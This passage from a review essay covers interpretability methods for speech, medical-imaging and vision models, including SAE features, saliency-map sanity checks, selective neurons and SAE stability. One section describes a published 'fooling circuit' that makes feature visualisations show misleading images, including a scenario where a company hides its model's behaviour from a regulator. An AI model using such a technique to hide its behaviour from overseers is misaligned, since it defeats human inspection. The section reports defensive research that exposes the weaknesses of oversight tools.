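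However, the measure isn't fully independent of the model, because its formula uses the model's attention. The model attends mostly to quiet stretches such as pauses and weak speech, so the measure mostly reflects the flux in those stretches. This selection may matter a great deal, since ordinary voice measurements predicted the disease much less well. The researchers also did not test whether switching off feature 61 changed the diagnosis.

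Another feature correlated at 0.74 with whether the person was speaking English or French, but at only −0.24 with the prediction. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, information can be easy to read from a model that makes little use of it.

In the study, both spectral flux and feature 61 also correlated with the volume of the putamen, a brain region involved in controlling movement, on MRI scans taken around the same time. They did not correlate significantly with the volumes of three nearby regions. This is a rare case of a feature correlating with a physical measurement taken without reference to speech. But if the analysis pooled patients and healthy people, the correlation could arise just because patients tend to have both flatter speech and a smaller putamen. A correlation among patients alone would be more convincing.

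### The cost of a sparse description

Wesp's imaging study, described below, and most protein studies report how much performance a classifier keeps when it uses SAE features. Research on audio codecs has made the lost performance the main result. A neural codec compresses sound into a short series of codes that other AI systems can store or generate. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how four codecs represent a speaker's accent.

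They trained one classifier on each codec's raw representation and another on the SAE's features, then subtracted the first F1 score from the second. The enzyme study lacked this comparison with raw activations. To separate two kinds of information, they then gave one classifier only the identities of the active features and another only their strengths, sorted from largest to smallest with the identities removed.

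The table shows the results for telling American from British accents when the SAE could use the fewest features. The ranges cover four dictionary sizes, and the losses are in percentage points.

| Codec | F1 on raw representation | Loss with SAE features | Loss with identities only | Loss with strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kbps) | 80.2 | 15.6–20.4 | 19.2–45.1 | 19.6–25.8 |
| DAC | 79.7 | 3.4–9.5 | 9.8–12.0 | 3.3–5.1 |
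| Mimi | 88.8 | 6.4–9.7 | 8.1–10.5 | 19.0–38.9 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | 4.5–6.3 | 6.8–7.2 | 23.6–29.4 |

For EnCodec, two of the four classifiers that used identities alone scored about 41. A classifier that always answered "American" would have scored the same, because about 70% of the test recordings were American. When the SAE could use more features, the losses shrank towards zero for most codecs.

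The DAC result is the hardest to reconcile with the usual practice of interpreting SAEs by naming their features. A classifier could identify the accent almost as well as before from a sorted list of feature strengths, without knowing which feature each strength belonged to. Naming DAC's features would therefore explain little about how it represents accent. The recordings came from 11 datasets, which may explain the result. If microphones or background noise differed between accents, the classifier could have used overall feature strength to recognize the dataset. Testing it on a dataset left out of training would show whether it did.

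The loss in performance measures only how much information survives in the sparse description, although Wang and colleagues call it a measure of interpretability. A feature could preserve accent perfectly and still make no sense to a listener. The loss is still useful to report, because an explanation of an SAE that has discarded a quarter of the performance can't be a full explanation of the codec.

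In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues changed the features and used other models to assess the resulting speech. They selected features that were more active for one group of speakers than another and used them to steer recordings from one group towards the other. Gender was the trait they could shift most reliably in both directions. Age was harder to shift, as steering made older speakers sound younger in all five codecs tested, but with EnCodec it never made young speakers sound older than they did without steering.

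Steering randomly chosen features in Mimi had a smaller effect than steering the selected ones, so the selected features are relevant. But steering generally made the words harder to recognise and lowered predicted sound quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features don't fully separate speaker traits from the rest of the speech. They also picked the features using the test recordings, so the effect on new speakers could be weaker.

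### Saliency maps and shortcuts in X-rays

Medical imaging researchers had reasons for caution before SAEs arrived. For years, their main tool was the saliency map, a picture meant to show which parts of an image drove a model's output. A map that highlights a patch of diseased lung looks like proof that the model has found the disease.

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun and colleagues tested eight kinds of saliency map. They checked whether the maps found the abnormality, stayed the same when the researchers retrained the model or changed its design, and changed when they randomised the model's weights. The randomisation test was first used on ordinary photographs. Every kind of map failed at least one check. The maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224 at locating collapsed lungs, where 1 is perfect, compared with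 0.404 for a network trained to outline them. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for the trained network.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven kinds of saliency map with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. All seven located the findings less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did. For the best method, the gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, where a doctor might most want help.

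A model can also focus on the wrong part of its input because of shortcut learning, which means relying on something that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). In the datasets that many groups were using, X-rays of infected and uninfected patients mostly came from different places, so a model could do well by recognising where an image came from.

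The COVID-19 models had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the sources they had trained on, but only about 0.7 to 0.8 on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps helped explain the gap by highlighting text markers near the edge of the film and the position of the patient's shoulders. Even if the maps are too imprecise to outline a disease, they can still show that a model is using a label outside the body.

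### Features in radiology models

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used about 910,000 CT and MRI slices to train SAEs on BiomedParse, a medical image model, and DINOv3, a general one. Classifiers for anatomy that used only the ten most useful features kept 87.8% of the AUROC they had with the full representation for BiomedParse, and 82.4% for DINOv3.

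These percentages overstate how much the features recover, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. BiomedParse's full representation scored 0.907, so guessing alone would "recover" 55% of it. Ten features scored about 0.80, which is 73% of the distance from guessing to the full score. The equivalent for DINOv3 is 61%. This is still a good result for ten features out of thousands, but they miss a considerable part of the full representation's performance.

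As a baseline, Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Some of these SAEs reconstructed its activations nearly as well as the SAEs for the trained model did, explaining up to 91.5% of the variation. But classifiers that used their features reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65. An SAE can therefore accurately reconstruct activations that contain little of medical interest, so reconstruction error is a poor way to judge whether its features are meaningful.

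The evidence for the individual labels is weaker. MedGemma, Google's medical image and language model, described the 100 most consistent features for each image model. A second copy was given the same images and five descriptions for each feature, four of which belonged to other features. It chose the right description for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. But the test used no new images, and the wrong descriptions could be easy to rule out, such as a head when the images showed an abdomen. In one demonstration, using BiomedParse's features to search for abdominal CT scans of elderly patients returned chest images.

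Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, ran a harder test on chest X-rays. MedGemma named each feature, then had to pick out the images that activated it from an equal number that did not. It reached at least 70% accuracy for 21 SAE features with distinct names, compared with two dimensions of the original model, MedCLIP. The SAE had 16 times as many candidates, but the distribution of scores also favoured the SAE. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the names among the features, so the names carried some information about them.

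However, the best feature reached only 82%, and several of the 21 names are variations on fluid around the right lung. An average feature was only slightly more specific to one diagnosis than a MedCLIP dimension, scoring 2.25 against 2.38, where lower means more specific.

Both studies concentrate on the features that worked best, whereas *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) scores nearly all of its features. The paper studies MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that reads a chest X-ray and writes the findings section of a report. GPT-4o described each feature, and a language model then used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. These predictions had an F1 above 0.75 for 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) and below 0.5 for 7,500 (46%).

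Even these figures slightly overstate how good the descriptions are. With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, a judge that always answered "active" would have an F1 of 0.67, so a description that scores 0.6 is worth very little. The labelling method may partly explain the poor results, though. Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the text that accompanied each X-ray, because they did not trust its reading of the images. GPT-4o therefore could not have given a good description of a feature for something visible that no report mentions.

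The researchers then steered high-scoring features on 7,906 cases and had a language model compare the reports before and after. In the best results, raising a feature for "describing findings without comparison to prior images" removed the comparisons from one report without changing the medical content. Raising a feature for fluid around the lungs made another report mention a small amount of fluid and a possible partial lung collapse, which often occurs with it.

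Such clean changes were rare. The most successful feature changed only the intended content in 11.3% of reports, and about 35% of attempts across all features changed nothing. Several features altered unrelated content in more than half of the reports while hardly affecting the intended content. One feature had the description "immediate notification of findings by telephone", with an F1 of 0.86. Raising it in one report did not add a telephone call, but did add a collapsed lung and fluid on the other side of the chest.

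Some of the failures don't indicate a real problem. A report that already describes fluid should not change when fluid is added, and the researchers counted even slight unrelated changes as side effects. But reporting a collapsed lung that a patient doesn't have could harm the patient. The telephone feature also shows that a description can predict when a feature is active but poorly predict the effect of raising it.

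### Pathology slides, scanners and hospitals

PathAI, a company that builds AI for diagnosing cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, trained SAEs on its own pathology model. According to *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), PathAI linked features to counts of particular cell types and found no such link in a model trained on natural images. Cell counts are a good outside check because anyone can repeat them without knowing what a feature is supposed to mean. The comparison between models also suggests that the features come from training on tissue.

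Renzulli and colleagues add that PathAI's features were more robust to confounding factors. This matters in pathology because two laboratories can cut, stain and scan the same tumour differently, and models encode these differences along with the biology. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can learn to predict a poor prognosis from traces of that hospital's scanner instead of from the tumour.

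In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to find and remove such features. All their images came from one centre in Hamburg, but they reproduced several of the differences that arise between hospitals. Two scanners each imaged the same 8,141 samples of prostate tissue, so any consistent difference between the paired images must come from the scanning.

The method has four steps:

1. Train an SAE with 3,840 features on images from both scanners.
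2. Train a linear classifier to tell from the features which scanner produced an image.
3. Set the features with the largest weights for the second scanner to zero.
4. Train another classifier, on images from the first scanner only, to predict whether the cancer will return within five years.

The researchers then tested the final classifier on both scanners and on four conditions that were not in its training data. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage.

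| Test images | Original representation | All SAE features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar scanners, average | 68.4 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Tissue from another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thinner slices | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thicker slices | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Four unseen conditions, average | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

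With 2,048 of the 3,840 features removed, the average for unseen conditions was still slightly below that of the original representation. It was higher with 3,000 removed and peaked with 3,500 removed, at less than one point above the original. Removing more features did not always help, since removing 1,024 gave 60.2, which is worse than removing none. Predictions for thin slices got worse with the SAE and never fully recovered. Witte and colleagues present these results as evidence that scanner information and biology are partly separate. A simpler explanation for the gain is that a classifier with 340 inputs overfits less than one with 3,840. To rule that out, they would need to remove 3,500 features at random and compare the predictions. They did compare targeted with random removal on a different measure, how strongly images cluster by scanner, and targeted removal worked better.

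### What the outside checks can catch

A model can label features only by properties it can detect and describe in words. Aparin and colleagues used one model to caption the clips that activated each feature and GPT-4o mini to combine the captions. This worked for ringing alarms and birdsong, but a feature for the sound "ba" received the label "a man is speaking", which was probably true of the clips. Comparing the feature's activations with a phonetic transcript exposes the error, because the feature is inactive during most of the man's speech. Acoustic measures can also identify properties that few people could name by ear, such as spectral flux, but researchers have to choose the measures beforehand. If a feature in the Parkinson's study had tracked something outside the list of 33 measures, the study would have missed it.

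Expert readers can catch mistakes that a model makes consistently when describing images. Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma both to name features and to test the names. If MedGemma mistakes fluid in the lungs for an infection, it will do so at both stages, and the wrong name will get a good score. A radiologist who sorted the images without seeing MedGemma's answers would notice the mistake. Neither that study nor the one by Wesp and colleagues included such a check, though both say experts should be involved. In pathology, *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* notes that experts have already reviewed features of Virchow2, another tissue model. The benchmark itself compares features with cell identities based on gene activity, so it doesn't rely on anyone's visual judgment.

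An expert can still miss a shortcut. Suppose that a feature responds to one hospital's scanner, and that most of the hospital's patients have aggressive cancer. The images that activate the feature most will show aggressive cancer, so a pathologist and a language model will both say that the feature detects it. On images from another hospital, the feature will stop tracking the disease. The COVID-19 classifiers failed in this way, and looking at their best examples would not have predicted how far their accuracy would fall.

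Testing at another hospital can reveal a problem but not its cause, and only if the shortcut differs between the two hospitals. The test must also involve a property that could plausibly depend on the hospital. Wesp et al. held out every scan from three of their ten institutions, which is a strict test, but their classifiers identified normal anatomy, and a liver looks much the same everywhere. Renzulli et al. and Bouzid et al. did have features named after diseases, but each team took its X-rays from a single hospital's collection. Their results don't yet show whether a feature for fluid around the lungs would still detect it in patients elsewhere.

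## What negative results came from research on image models?

Researchers who study image classifiers have published evidence against several of their own tools: saliency maps, selective neurons, synthetic images and, most recently, a type of SAE. Most of these results drew replies, some of which changed what conclusions the results can support. Before Arun and colleagues tested saliency maps on X-rays in 2021, other researchers had found that some kinds, but not all, fail a basic check on ordinary photographs.

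### Saliency maps from randomised networks

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. For each pixel, it records how much the network's score for a class would change if the pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through the network, which makes the picture look cleaner. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar with the gradient averaged over scaled versions of the image.

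Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a saliency map can't explain a network unless it depends on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each step until no trained weights remained. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

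Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, did not change even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Objects have edges, so a viewer can easily mistake such a picture for an explanation.

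For the two methods that multiply by the input, Adebayo and colleagues got different results depending on how they compared the maps. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0, 2 and 10. A trained network's gradient of (0.5, −0.3, 0.4) gives the map (0, −0.6, 4), and a random network's gradient of (−0.2, 0.4, −0.3) gives (0, 0.8, −3). If the signs are ignored, both maps rank the pixels in the same order because the image dominates the product, but keeping the signs reverses the order. In the real experiment, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the signed rank correlation had dropped to zero almost immediately.

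Sundararajan and Taly replied that the sign of an attribution carries meaning in integrated gradients, so the method passes if the test keeps the sign. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that a small change, using the gradients for all labels instead of only the chosen one, lets gradient × input pass too, so passing may be quite easy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the failed checks to the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it, and a random network's map may well do the same. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfect. They designed tasks in which the relevant object was only part of the picture, such as naming an espresso placed next to a baboon. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation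 highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation isn't always insensitive to the model. But Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps, the kind of evidence that the original study had warned about. The original failure also still applies when the method is used on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that a map should depend on the model, but concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

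Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the test itself. One is in SSIM, a popular measure of how similar two images look. Part of its formula for two patches A and B is

(2·cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. A low score counts as good, because it means the map changed. With both variances at 1 and C at 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.5 score about 0.50, while two maps of pure noise score 0.005. A noisy method can therefore do very well without explaining anything, and gradient maps are noisy.

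The randomisation test's other fault is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, it can't affect the network's output whatever the upper layers do, so an accurate map should still leave it blank. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If one of two equally large groups of activations is ten times as strong as the other and pushes a neuron up, the chance that the weaker group pushes it up even more is only about 3%. Binder and colleagues also blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation, which does poorly on the randomisation test, clearly beat the plain gradient on this measure.

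They concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods. This seems right, though the argument about lower layers doesn't account for a map that stays the same when the lower layers are random too.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on text classifiers and found that the conclusions for images did not transfer directly. Language researchers can therefore use the same checks, but have to rerun them on language models instead of relying on the image results.

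Image researchers still use the randomisation test, mostly with these criticisms in mind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the test but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic.

Recent results also show that whether a map passes a randomisation test can depend on which layers are randomised and how similarity is measured. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, compared maps before and after randomising the final classifier. The rank correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad's maps changed a lot only when the randomisation reached earlier layers, which is consistent with the argument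 about lower layers. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. That map would fail the test on cosine similarity but pass it on patch overlap.

### Do selective neurons matter?

A neuron that responds strongly to one class, such as cats, looks like an important part of how a network recognises that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether it is. They borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

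selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. A score of 0 means the neuron responds equally to every class.

They then switched off neurons one at a time (in convolutional networks, whole channels) and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled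 photographs, there was also no sign that selective channels mattered more.

Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons might therefore mislead. They also cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A neuron that detects curves helps to recognise many kinds of object, so it would have low class selectivity even if it were very useful. The result doesn't count against the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues later studied.

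Follow-up work gave mixed results. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the finding for single neurons, but selective neurons did seem to help when many neurons were removed together. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective neuron often lowers accuracy on particular classes while raising it on others, so the damage is hard to see in overall accuracy. Ukita found that removing neurons tuned to the angle of an edge did more harm than removing untuned ones. In language networks, Dalvi and colleagues found that neurons selective for linguistic features mattered more than others, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest got an unclear result for a well-known neuron that tracks sentiment.

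Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, thought that ablation itself was part of the problem. Redundancy can hide a neuron's importance, and ablation can only show what happens to a network that has already learned to rely on its neurons, not whether it needed selective neurons in the first place. So they changed the training instead. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

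A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α at −1, ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, rose from 51.57% to 53.60%, while its average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at the highest setting ResNet18's accuracy dropped to about 25%.

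The selectivity could have moved from single neurons to directions that combine several neurons. This is plausible because, under the superposition hypothesis, networks store concepts in such directions anyway. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. A classifier has to separate the classes to give an answer, so some class-selective directions near the output are probably unavoidable. The experiments show that image classifiers can work well without class-selective neurons, but not that the selective neurons in an ordinary network are useless.

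Since then, much of the work has moved from neurons to SAE features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The researchers and 16 non-experts rated pictures of what activated each neuron or feature, without knowing which was which. Both groups found the SAE features easier to interpret in every layer. The researchers also looked for circuits and measured how much of the model's behaviour each one reproduced. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, those made of features scored 94.1% in the main model, compared with 61.4% for those made of neurons and 30.2% for randomly chosen features.

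This is good evidence that features are a better unit for these models, but it doesn't settle whether the easiest features to interpret also matter most. To find out, someone would have to repeat the original experiment with features, ablating them one at a time and correlating the damage with how clearly each feature responds to one thing.

### Synthetic images that excite a neuron

Feature visualisation is an attempt to show what a neuron responds to by making a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. For a neuron that responds to feathers, the result might be an image full of feather-like texture.

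Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this procedure gives the wrong picture. They used the fact that a synthetic image is easy to tell from a photograph at every stage of its creation. Their fooling circuit has a small classifier E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and it connects an existing feather neuron F and doughnut neuron D to a new neuron A. In simplified form:

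A = ReLU(D − k·E) + ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

where k is a large number, say 100. Suppose that a photograph gives F = 8 and D = 2. E is 1, so the first part is ReLU(−98), which is 0, and A equals 8, just like the feather neuron. For a synthetic image with the same values, E is 0, the second part vanishes and A equals 2, the value of the doughnut neuron. A program that tries to raise A will therefore draw a doughnut, although A responds only to feathers in photographs.

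Geirhos and colleagues altered an image classifier so that the visualisations of every neuron in its last layer showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which didn't need a separate classifier to tell visualisations from natural images, added units that stay inactive on natural images but respond to the unusually strong activations that visualisation produces. In one layer of another network, this made all 512 visualisations nearly identical without changing accuracy.

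Someone would have to tamper with the network to make its feature visualisations misleading in this way, and the researchers think this will rarely be a realistic threat. They give one case that matters for safety, in which a company hides part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on feature visualisation. Their main purpose, though, was to show that a visualisation can fail to reflect a neuron's normal behaviour.

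They then looked for the same problem in ordinary networks, with a check modelled on the one for saliency maps. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how a network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. For comparison, they measured how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class and for two of different classes. The network processed the visualisations largely along different paths from photographs.

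That is a reason for caution, but it is less damaging than the doctored networks. Synthetic images are extreme by design, so some difference is expected, and such an image could still correctly show a texture that the neuron detects. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualisation can be guaranteed reliable only when a lot is already known about the network. They still regard it as a useful tool, but one that needs to be used alongside other methods.

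In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether such pictures help people predict what a neuron will do. They showed each participant nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that activates the neuron more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons from nine models.

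People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs. They did worse with synthetic images in every model where the researchers tested both. This included a model trained to resist misleading changes to its input, which many expected to give clearer visualisations. Its synthetic images did help people more than those of the ordinary version. The 80% figure also overstates how interpretable the neurons are, because the two test photographs were the most and least activating ones available. Scores fell dramatically when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs.

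Bigger models were no easier to interpret. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, a network from almost a decade earlier. There was some reason to hope larger networks would do better, since they have room to give more concepts their own neuron. But 89 million weights is tiny compared with current language models, and the experiment tested only single neurons, so it doesn't show whether SAE features become clearer with scale.

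In line with these results, Kim and colleagues labelled their features with real images and marked the patch that activated each feature most. However, their raters only judged whether a feature looked interpretable. The prediction task is stricter, because a person can feel sure about a feature's meaning and still pick the wrong photograph.

### Do SAEs find the same features twice?

SAEs have a different weakness. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on several vision models and found that changing only the random seed gave very different dictionaries, as earlier work on language models had also reported. They measured this with a matching score. Each feature in one dictionary gets a different partner in the other, and the pairing is chosen to make the average cosine similarity between partners as high as possible:

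stability = max over all pairings of (1/n) × (cos(a₁, partner of a₁) + … + cos(aₙ, partner of aₙ))

The table gives invented similarities between two dictionaries of three features each.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The best pairing is a₁ with b₂, a₂ with b₁ and a₃ with b₃, which gives a score of (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.60)/3 = 0.75. Pairing a₁ with b₁, the closest match in the table, leaves a₂ with a poor match and gives an average of at most 0.60. If features could share partners, the average would be 0.78, so the rule against sharing makes the score slightly stricter. Aparin and colleagues compared speech features by checking whether they were active at the same moments, so their percentages aren't comparable with this score.

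For DINOv2, a widely used vision model, TopK SAEs scored an average of 0.54. Fel and colleagues read this as roughly half the concepts surviving a change of seed, but the same average could also mean that nearly every feature has a mediocre match. A histogram of the individual similarities would distinguish the two.

Their remedy was the archetypal SAE. An ordinary SAE can point its features in any direction. In an archetypal SAE, every feature must be a weighted average of points taken from the data:

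D = W·C

C holds the centres of clusters of real activations, found with the standard k-means method. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each feature is a weighted average of those centres. A relaxed version also lets each feature move a short distance from this average. On DINOv2, the relaxed version reached a stability of 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89.5% for the TopK SAE. Tying features to the data seemed to have solved the problem with little loss.

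Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability of archetypal SAEs came from their initialization. In the published code, W begins as the identity matrix, so the dictionary begins as a copy of the cluster centres, which are the same for every run. Two archetypal SAEs therefore start with identical dictionaries, while two ordinary SAEs start with unrelated ones. The high final score may only mean that the archetypal runs never moved far apart.

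To separate the two explanations, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting point but not the archetypal constraint. The table shows distance (1 minus the matching score), so lower means more alike. Pythia-160m is a small language model.

| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m | Variation explained, DINOv2 | Variation explained, Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
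| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 57.3% | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | Shared cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 | 54.2% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary | Shared cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 57.0% | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most stable of the three. Both kinds of SAE in the lower two rows began at a distance of zero, so the constraint let the runs drift further apart. Brzozowski and Chung also report results for an archetypal SAE with its constraint switched off, which are identical to the bottom row. As they explain, it is the same computation written another way, so it isn't extra evidence.

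Stability means that two runs agree at the end, while stabilisation means that runs that start apart move together during training. Only stabilisation suggests that the data are steering the SAE towards particular features. In a test for stabilisation on Pythia-160m, archetypal SAEs started from random dictionaries, and the distance to the nearest match fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs it fell to about 0.17, so the archetypal runs converged, but more slowly than the ordinary ones.

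Their other objection is to cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two directions from zero. If all the activations lie far from zero on the same side, they all look similar. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and the similarity is −1. In the DINOv2 experiment, this correction reduced the average similarity between cluster centres from 0.298 to about zero. For Pythia-160m, it fell from 0.362 to about zero.

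Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. The original experiments may have used other code, so the published scores may still have been corrected. The objection about starting points doesn't depend on this, since the results in the table use corrected activations.

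The case against the archetypal constraint as a source of stability is strong but rests on small experiments. The vision test used images of a single class, rabbits, and the language test used one layer of one model. Neither varied the settings much. More importantly, the test with random starting dictionaries used the language model, whereas the original claim was about vision models. Another useful test would be to run k-means separately for each SAE, on different samples of the data. If the dictionaries still agreed, their shared start would reflect something real about the data and not just the reuse of one starting dictionary.

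Archetypal SAEs may have other advantages. In one of the original tests, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether single features could be used to identify which objects were present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE had an accuracy of 94%, compared with 81% for the TopK SAE. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the method has benefits of this kind. But the collage test, like the stability test, lacks a comparison with an ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centres.

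## Do alignment researchers cite this work?

Alignment researchers cite work on image models fairly often, but they seem to hardly ever cite interpretability work on proteins, cells or medical scans. The best evidence is the long survey that Barez and colleagues published in November 2026. Its reference list has about 30 entries on explaining image models, one on explaining models of sound, and none on models of proteins, genomes, cells or medical scans. Part of the reason is social, since safety-motivated interpretability developed separately even from older research on language models, although both groups studied the same kind of model with much the same methods.

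### How two communities formed

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), language researchers were publishing studies of the insides of neural networks by 2016. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, devoted to this work, took place in 2018, and ACL, a leading conference on language processing, gave the subject its own track in 2020. Some speech researchers belonged to this community. Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała, who helped organise the first workshop, later co-wrote the comparison of trained and untrained speech models.

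The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from research on images. Chris Olah coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt. Machine learning was largely about images then. At ICML in 2020, over three times as many papers cited the main computer-vision conference as cited any language conference. The circuits approach was new in image research, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, others were already studying attention, neurons and probes in them, and sometimes testing their findings with interventions. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard the group's goals and methods as a direct continuation of that earlier work.

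Many of the newcomers had no background in language research, and some had none in machine learning. They came because they thought language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, in case it helped others build dangerous systems. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed, and popular guides for its new members often began the history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

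As a result, researchers sometimes credited the wrong work. In a widely used 2022 guide, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to a paper by Meng and colleagues from that year, but two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Jesse Vig led one of those groups, in the same year as the study of attention in protein models. Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic, but not the paper by Meng and colleagues.

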